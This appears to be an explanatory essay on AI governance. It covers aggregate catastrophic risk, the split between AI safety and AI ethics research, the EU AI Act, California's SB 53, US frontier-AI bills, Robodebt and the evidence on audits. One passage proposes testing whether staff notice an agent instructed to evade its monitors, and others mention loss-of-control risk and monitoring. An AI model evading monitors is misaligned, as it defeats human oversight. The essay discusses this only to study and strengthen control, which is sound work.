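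Some evidence suggests that the use of AI can grow faster than its reliability improves. At the software company that He and colleagues describe, the number of code changes that engineers later reversed roughly tripled along with output. But more failures don't always mean more harm overall. Waymo's cars still injure people, though far fewer than human drivers would over the same distance. Krueger's argument is strongest when a system adds a new danger instead of replacing an existing one.

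Anthropic's delay in training a recent model is a partial counterexample, because the company put security ahead of speed, at least for a while. Companies also have good commercial reasons to avoid failures their customers would notice. These reasons are weaker for a rare catastrophe, as Krueger illustrates with a system that would earn its owner $1 billion but has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. With eight billion people alive, that is 8,000 expected deaths, while the owner's chance of dying is only one in a million.

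Krueger says that if such systems exist, everyone will probably die very quickly, but that would require a great many of them. If each carries an independent one-in-a-million risk, the combined risk is only about 0.1% for 1,000 systems but about 63% for a million. Each owner could consider their own risk negligible while the total became enormous, which is why Krueger calls safety a common good.

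None of this makes alignment research a mistake, since the problem remains as long as systems are only half-aligned. Krueger concludes that technical researchers should do much more to support governance, and that society may have to forgo AI to a significant extent for a long time. He adds that AI ethics researchers have relevant expertise, but that as far as he can tell, nobody in his own community really understands it.

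### How separate the two research communities are

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured the separation between AI safety and AI ethics research. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used 114 safety keywords, 102 ethics keywords and a language model to select 6,442 relevant papers by 20,690 authors. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords, and 609 (9.5%) both.

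They then examined coauthorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were within one community, so about one in six linked the two. This separation is substantial, since random pairing between two groups of similar size would put only about half of collaborations within a community.

However, Roytburg and Miller overstate their finding when they describe the 83.1% as collaborations between people who work exclusively on one side. Their own classification labels 51% of these authors "mixed", meaning their work has keywords from both sides. An author with only safety papers and an author with only ethics papers can't have written a paper together, because it would have to be both purely safety and purely ethics. The collaborations across the divide must therefore involve mixed authors, whom the calculation probably assigned to whichever side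 was closer.

Authors with unusually many collaborators connect the safety and ethics communities. The top 1%, about 46 people, lie on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the two sides. Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact is fragile because it depends on a few individuals. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 1% still lay on 52.9% of the chains, so most of this concentration comes from a few prolific researchers who connect the whole field. A better sign of separation is that only 16.9% of pairs of safety and ethics researchers were within five co-author steps, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random.

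Roytburg and Miller link the divide to two complaints. People on the ethics side say concern about speculative catastrophes diverts money and attention from people AI is already harming. From an engineering point of view, calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" can be too vague to build into a system. Both complaints are about priorities and methods, and neither shows whether institutions could contain a highly capable agent.

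The data can't settle that either. Co-authorship is only one way to exchange ideas, and safety researchers may read ethics papers without working with the people who wrote them. The study also leaves out company reports and online forums, although Valenzuela and Harding describe the Alignment Forum as a substitute for a journal in AI safety. Its keywords identify subjects rather than approaches, so someone who writes a mathematical definition of fairness would probably count as an ethics researcher, even though Selbst and colleagues would recognise the engineering framing in the work. Krueger's talk about incentives would probably count as safety.

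Still, the separation may help explain why so few experiments test both sides' claims together. Li and colleagues tested whether software safeguards could restrain an agent, but their test did not include a company's staff. Carlucci and colleagues analysed a company's staff and procedures without a real agent trying to get past them. A more direct test would place an agent instructed to evade its monitors inside a copy of a company's systems, then measure whether the reviewers and managers noticed in time to stop it.

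## How the two approaches shape laws, standards and company rules

An AI company will test its reviewers and managers against a hostile agent only if it chooses to or has to. In *Pluralism in AI Governance*, Wa Nkongolo (2026) calls regulation a "value translation layer" because it turns broad aims such as fairness into duties that an authority can enforce. Under the engineering framing, these duties mostly concern the system. A developer may have to run certain tests, meet a technical standard, add safeguards once a model reaches a given level of ability (a capability threshold), or show that a product meets legal requirements before selling it (a conformity assessment). Under the sociotechnical framing, the duties concern the people around the system. An organisation may have to assess whom the system could harm, consult its workers, report accidents, or let people appeal.

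A rule that the hospital program must miss no more than 5% of urgent patients is easy to check against past records, but it doesn't cover how the program affects everyone in the waiting room. A much broader rule could require the hospital to consider those effects, but an inspector would struggle to tell when the hospital had broken it.

### The hospital program under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, combines both kinds of duty. It bans a few uses of AI, sets detailed rules for "high-risk" uses and leaves most others alone. The high-risk uses include sorting emergency patients, which would cover the hospital's program.

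The vendor must do most of the work. Under Article 9, it must identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the program's life. It must also test the program against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. This is a control loop in which violated rights count as losses, just as injuries do. However, Article 9 covers only risks that the vendor can reasonably reduce through the program's design or the technical information it supplies. It doesn't cover a shortage of nurses, even though that may determine how dangerous the false alarms are.

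Article 14 requires the vendor to build the program so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override a score and stop the program. The hospital then has to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. People often follow a machine that is usually right, so a warning in the manual and an override button will probably not be enough.

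Article 27 draws a wider boundary. Before using the program, a public hospital, or a private one that provides public services, must assess its impact on fundamental rights. The assessment must describe how the hospital will use the program, which groups this may affect, what harm they could suffer, who will oversee the program, and how people can complain. It ought to include the fifty extra hours of nursing time. The hospital must send the results to a regulator but doesn't need the regulator's approval. It doesn't have to consult patients either, since the Act's introductory text only suggests that organisations could involve the groups affected.

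Workers and patients get fairly modest rights. The Act requires employers to tell workers before using a high-risk system on them, but not to negotiate. German law gives employees more influence, because an employer can't introduce technology that can monitor staff without the agreement of the elected works council or a ruling from an arbitration panel. Patients can ask for an explanation of the program's role in a decision that significantly affects them. The right to contest a decision comes from data protection law and generally covers only fully automated decisions, so it wouldn't help a patient sorted by a nurse using the program's advice.

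### Waiting for the standards

The vendor must complete a conformity assessment before selling the program. For most uses on the high-risk list, the vendor does the assessment itself. If the program also counts as a medical device, the vendor follows the procedure for medical devices, which often involves an outside assessor.

The Act's wording gives engineers few specific requirements to meet. For example, it requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, so the vendor can't tell from it whether missing 5% of urgent patients is acceptable. Harmonised standards are meant to supply this detail. European standards bodies write them at the request of the European Commission. A company that follows one has a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume it complies unless there is evidence that it doesn't.

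According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines for the standards in April and August 2025. They published the first harmonised standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules, citing these delays and the slow appointment of national authorities.

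| Duty | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices | Most in force since February 2025 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| Rules for general-purpose models | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Risk management, human oversight and impact assessment for listed uses | Postponed from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
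| Risk management and human oversight for AI in regulated products | Postponed from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 |

Lawmakers postponed the impact assessment along with the technical requirements, although a hospital could describe the effects on its patients without waiting for a technical standard. They also lightened some social duties. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now have to "take measures to support" this knowledge, without guaranteeing any particular level. For the impact assessment, the EU's AI Office will produce a questionnaire, possibly with an automated tool, and organisations can refer to sections of their data protection assessments instead of repeating them. This will save time, but it will also make it easier for a hospital to complete the questionnaire without consulting its nurses.

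The transitional rules could discourage vendors from fixing serious weaknesses. A vendor that sells the first copy of a program before the high-risk rules apply can keep selling it afterwards without meeting them, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A redesign to fix a weakness would make the vendor subject to all the new duties at once. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends in August 2030.

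People also disagree about what standards should cover. During the negotiations, two committees of the European Parliament proposed that standards should cover risks to rights, the environment and society, along with other "democratic and sociotechnical aspects". Chen and Metcalf note in *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* that this proposal failed and that the final text focuses on technical standards. But setting a technical standard can still involve a social choice, since a body that limits unequal error rates has to decide how much inequality to allow.

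The new ban on systems that make intimate images of people without their consent combines a social aim with a technical test. Companies may not sell a system intended for this purpose. They also may not sell one for which such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", unless it has adequate safeguards. An inspector can test for reproducibility by trying to produce the images. The safeguards must also correct misuse that people observe or report, which makes victims' complaints part of how the system is controlled.

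### A threshold for general-purpose models

A chatbot has no single purpose, so lawmakers couldn't classify it by its use. The AI Act instead presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers can estimate this in advance:

calculations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) takes about 9 × 10²⁴ calculations, just below the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens, training would take 1.02 × 10²⁵ calculations and the stricter rules would apply, although the model's abilities would hardly differ. A developer can also make a model more capable by letting it calculate for longer before it answers, which doesn't affect the training total.

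The threshold is easy to check and hard to dispute, and a company knows before training starts whether its model will cross it. The Act addresses some of the threshold's weaknesses by letting the Commission add models that fall below it and letting developers argue that a model above it poses no systemic risk. But the threshold measures the computation used in training, and even a good measure of a model's ability would give little information about who will use the model or for what.

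Developers of models above the threshold must evaluate them, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how to do this. Its safety chapter requires companies to examine the risks of mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, look for other systemic risks, and decide in advance how much risk they will accept. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

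Companies can use the code to show that they comply, but using it does not give them a presumption of conformity. As of October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested harmonised standards for these models, according to the European Parliament.

### Rules that companies write for themselves

In the United States, the best-known general guidance is the AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. It describes AI systems as "inherently socio-technical in nature". The framework has four functions: "map" (understanding the setting and the people affected), "measure" (testing and monitoring), "manage" (acting on the results) and "govern" (establishing who is responsible). Together they form a control loop that includes the organisation itself. The framework doesn't prescribe how much risk is tolerable, so each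 organisation chooses its own target.

The framework is voluntary, although following NIST's guidance can help a company defend itself under a Texas AI law that took effect in January 2026. Its social content is politically contested. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended removing the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. This would change what organisations look for when they map a system, even if the four functions stayed the same.

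The leading AI companies' own safety frameworks mostly follow the engineering approach. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each describe dangerous abilities, such as giving serious help to someone making a biological weapon, and list the safeguards a model needs once it has them. These commitments resemble the safety filter's rule for intervening, except that executives decide whether the condition has been met and can change the rule. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

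California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, gave AI developers' safety frameworks legal force. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report severe dangers. New York and Illinois have since passed laws that also combine transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

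SB 53 requires a company to keep the commitments in its framework but largely lets the company choose them. A company that commits to stop deployment if its monitor misses more than 1% of harmful actions can clearly violate that commitment. It would be harder to show that a company had violated a commitment to "consider appropriate measures", so the law gives lawyers a reason to prefer vague language. A company can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the full duties. Under the AI Act, fines for developers of general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

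Still, publication lets outsiders compare companies and find gaps, as Carlucci and colleagues did when they looked for missing responsibilities. Much of the law's effect will also depend on how California uses its powers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) argues that how the state implements the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

SB 53's definition of catastrophe requires a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage. A harm that reaches hundreds of thousands of people a little at a time would probably not count.

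### Three questions for policymakers

In a policy brief for Data & Society, a New York research institute that studies the social effects of technology, Brian Chen and Jacob Metcalf argue that regulators focus too much on correcting algorithms and data. They consider these corrections necessary, but argue that the focus on them implies that a developer's responsibility ends with the technical system. They want policymakers to ask three questions.

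A sociotechnical approach to AI includes examining the systems around the technology. One example is Sepsis Watch, a program at Duke University Hospital that helps staff detect sepsis. Its designers had planned around doctors' expertise, but nurses and technicians did most of the work of using the program and interpreting its output. The program was effective partly because these staff found ways to repair the disruption it caused.

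In 2016, Congress required home care workers paid through Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, to record their visits electronically. The apps used for this tracked workers' locations and activities to reduce fraud and wasted time. But much care work doesn't divide into separate tasks, and the apps left workers feeling burdened and watched, problems that even perfect accuracy would not have fixed.

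The question "What power inequalities are at play?" applies to how OpenAI built a filter to stop a chatbot from producing abusive text. The filter required labeled examples of such text, so OpenAI hired a contractor whose poorly paid workers in Kenya had to read descriptions of sexual abuse and violence. The filter protected users, but building it harmed workers who had little influence over the arrangement.

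Chen and Metcalf's *Answering Three Sociotechnical Questions* turns its questions into recommendations, including evaluating systems in real use as well as auditing their technical performance, giving workers a say in workplace technology, guaranteeing an appeal to a person, and ending uses that don't demonstrably work. These are specific enough for a legislature to write into law. More controversially, Chen and Metcalf would prohibit AI in decisions about public benefits and in the criminal legal system, however accurate it is. That ban would be easy to enforce, but it would also block a tool that wrongly denied benefits to fewer people than the existing staff do.

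### What a conformity check would have found in Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a useful test of both approaches because its technology was simple. The government used it from 2015 to 2019 to find supposedly overpaid welfare recipients. The law based benefits on a person's actual income in each fortnight. The tax office had only annual income, so the scheme often divided that figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for every fortnight.

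Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. The benefit is A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100.

| | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight while claiming | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Correct benefit per fortnight | A$500 | A$50 |
| Correct total for 13 fortnights | A$6,500 | A$650 |
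| Apparent debt | A$0 | A$5,850 |

The person has reported everything honestly and owes nothing, but receives a demand for A$5,850. To dispute it, they may have to find payslips from several years earlier. In 2021, a Federal Court judge put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in its 2023 report.

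Technical testing could have exposed the false debts, but only if someone had first translated the law into the right test. If the specification had been to divide annual income by 26 and apply the benefit formula, a conformity check would have found nothing wrong, because the software did this correctly. A better specification would have required the result to match each person's legal entitlement. An engineer could then have compared a few hundred averaged results with real payslips and found the error within days.

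Today's AI rules might not have applied to Robodebt, which estimated people's fortnightly income by dividing their annual income by 26. The EU's AI Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its introductory text excludes those that only follow rules written by people. The Act lists reclaiming benefits as a high-risk use, but Robodebt would probably have fallen outside it because it wasn't AI. Chen and Metcalf's proposed ban on AI in benefits decisions might not have covered it for the same reason.

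An impact assessment would have covered the right subject, since the three questions would have led officials to the people who had lost their payslips and had less power than the department. But officials already had much of the information it would have gathered. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with the law, and the Royal Commission found that the proposal sent to Cabinet left out both the averaging and the need to change the law. Officials could have left both out of an impact assessment too.

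People could also appeal, and from 2017 tribunal members ruled that averaging didn't prove a debt. The department accepted these rulings without appealing, so they set no precedent, and it kept sending similar demands. In control terms, the tribunal detected the error but could correct it only one person at a time. The department stopped using averages as proof only in 2019, when the Federal Court was about to consider whether the practice was legal.

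The Royal Commission recommended a legal framework for automated government decisions, with business rules and algorithms open to independent experts. It also recommended a body with power to monitor and audit those decisions. Such a body could have noticed that people kept winning at the tribunal with the same argument. It would also have needed to publish its findings or order changes, because the department had been able to ignore the tribunal's reasoning.

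### Regulating the model, the company or the pace

American lawmakers are considering binding national rules for the most capable models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals, none of which is law. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined another plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026).

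| Proposal | Rules for the model | Rules for the company | Rules for the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent evaluation, power to block | No binding federal safety standards | None |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release, based on independent evaluation | Mainly through the approval process | None |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government standards and tests before internal or public use | Government evaluators inside, liability for harm to others | Limits on growth in capabilities or in the resources used |
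| Amodei's plan | Outside testing, power to block risky training | Risk assessments, evaluators inside | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next |

The FRONTIER Act began in July with a focus on the company. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the original bill based developers' duties on their size. These duties included risk-management frameworks, audits and incident reports. The bill also sought national standards so that rules would not vary from state to state. None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws.

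Licensing models, as the MONITOR Act would, gives a regulator a clear point at which to refuse approval. But an internal agent can do damage before anyone applies to release it. The draft SAFE AI Act addresses this by also requiring tests before internal use. Evaluators placed inside the company could also see how staff respond to alerts, which a test of the model alone leaves out. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, calls truly independent monitors one of the most promising suggestions. These monitors would need to stay independent while working every day beside the people they monitor.

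The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act draft would make developers pay for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A company could choose its own precautions and would have a reason to look for risks that official tests don't cover. Liability works best for harms that a company can afford to pay for, and would only weakly deter a catastrophe whose damages far exceeded what the company could pay.

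Rules about pace are the newest of these ideas, and they address the delay in the control loop. Suppose evaluators need 60 days to test a model, while the company uses each model to help build a stronger one every 30 days. By the time the evaluators report a problem, the company has built two more models that may share it. A required 60-day wait would let the evaluators finish before the company builds the next model. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act draft the first bill to address this problem directly. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, require "meaningful human oversight" of AI development, which could in effect rule out fully automated research.

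To limit growth in capabilities, however, the government would need a reliable way to measure it. A company could keep its score on an official benchmark within the limit while its model improved at something else. Computing power is easier to measure, but better algorithms can produce more capable models with the same amount. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act draft would also not take effect until 18 months after it became law, although the government could issue emergency stop orders almost at once.

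People also disagree about how much of this the companies should write. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that an earlier draft Anthropic had circulated among lawmakers was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might even make a dangerous release harder to prevent. In a letter to Senate leaders published by ARI (2026), an advocacy group for responsible innovation, a coalition of organisations called for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits, arguing that voluntary transparency extends only as far as companies allow.

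These proposals focus on severe risks and on developers. If a hospital bought a model, their main provisions would do little for its nurses or patients, who would still depend on health regulation, employment law and the courts.

### Whether audits and assessments change outcomes

Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Evidence from pollution auditing suggests that auditors' accuracy depends heavily on who chooses and pays them. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. The plants normally hired their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned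 the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

AI auditors often lack the agreed units and legal limits that pollution auditors have. The experiment is still strong evidence that an audit can change what companies do if the auditor doesn't depend on the company for the next contract.

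Publicity can also push companies to improve their systems. The 2018 study *Gender Shades* found that commercial programs for identifying gender from photographs made far more mistakes about darker-skinned women than about lighter-skinned men. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested the programs from the three companies named in that study and tested programs from two companies it had not covered. The three named companies had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. The other two had error rates of 22.5% and 31.4% for this group. Nobody knows how much those two had changed, because the original study had not tested them, but the contrast suggests that being named helped.

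Legal duties to audit have a poorer record. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an annual bias audit and publish the results. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports. Employers decide for themselves whether a tool influences hiring enough for the law to apply, so the investigators couldn't tell which of the other employers were breaking it. New York State's comptroller examined the city's enforcement in 2025. City officials had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

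There is much less evidence about impact assessments. Canada's federal government has required them for automated decisions for several years, but it is hard to know what its agencies would have done without them. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025) describes a single well-documented case. Amsterdam developed a program to select welfare applications for investigation, tested it for bias and consulted a council that represents welfare recipients. The council objected to the whole idea, but the city went ahead with a pilot. Engineers had corrected an early bias against people without Dutch nationality, but in the pilot the program wrongly flagged Dutch citizens more often than non-Dutch applicants, and women more often than men. It also did no better than the city's caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation,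 and the city abandoned it.

The council's objection had not stopped the program, which had looked ready in laboratory tests. The pilot changed the decision because it compared the program with the existing process, on real applications, before the city had committed to using it.
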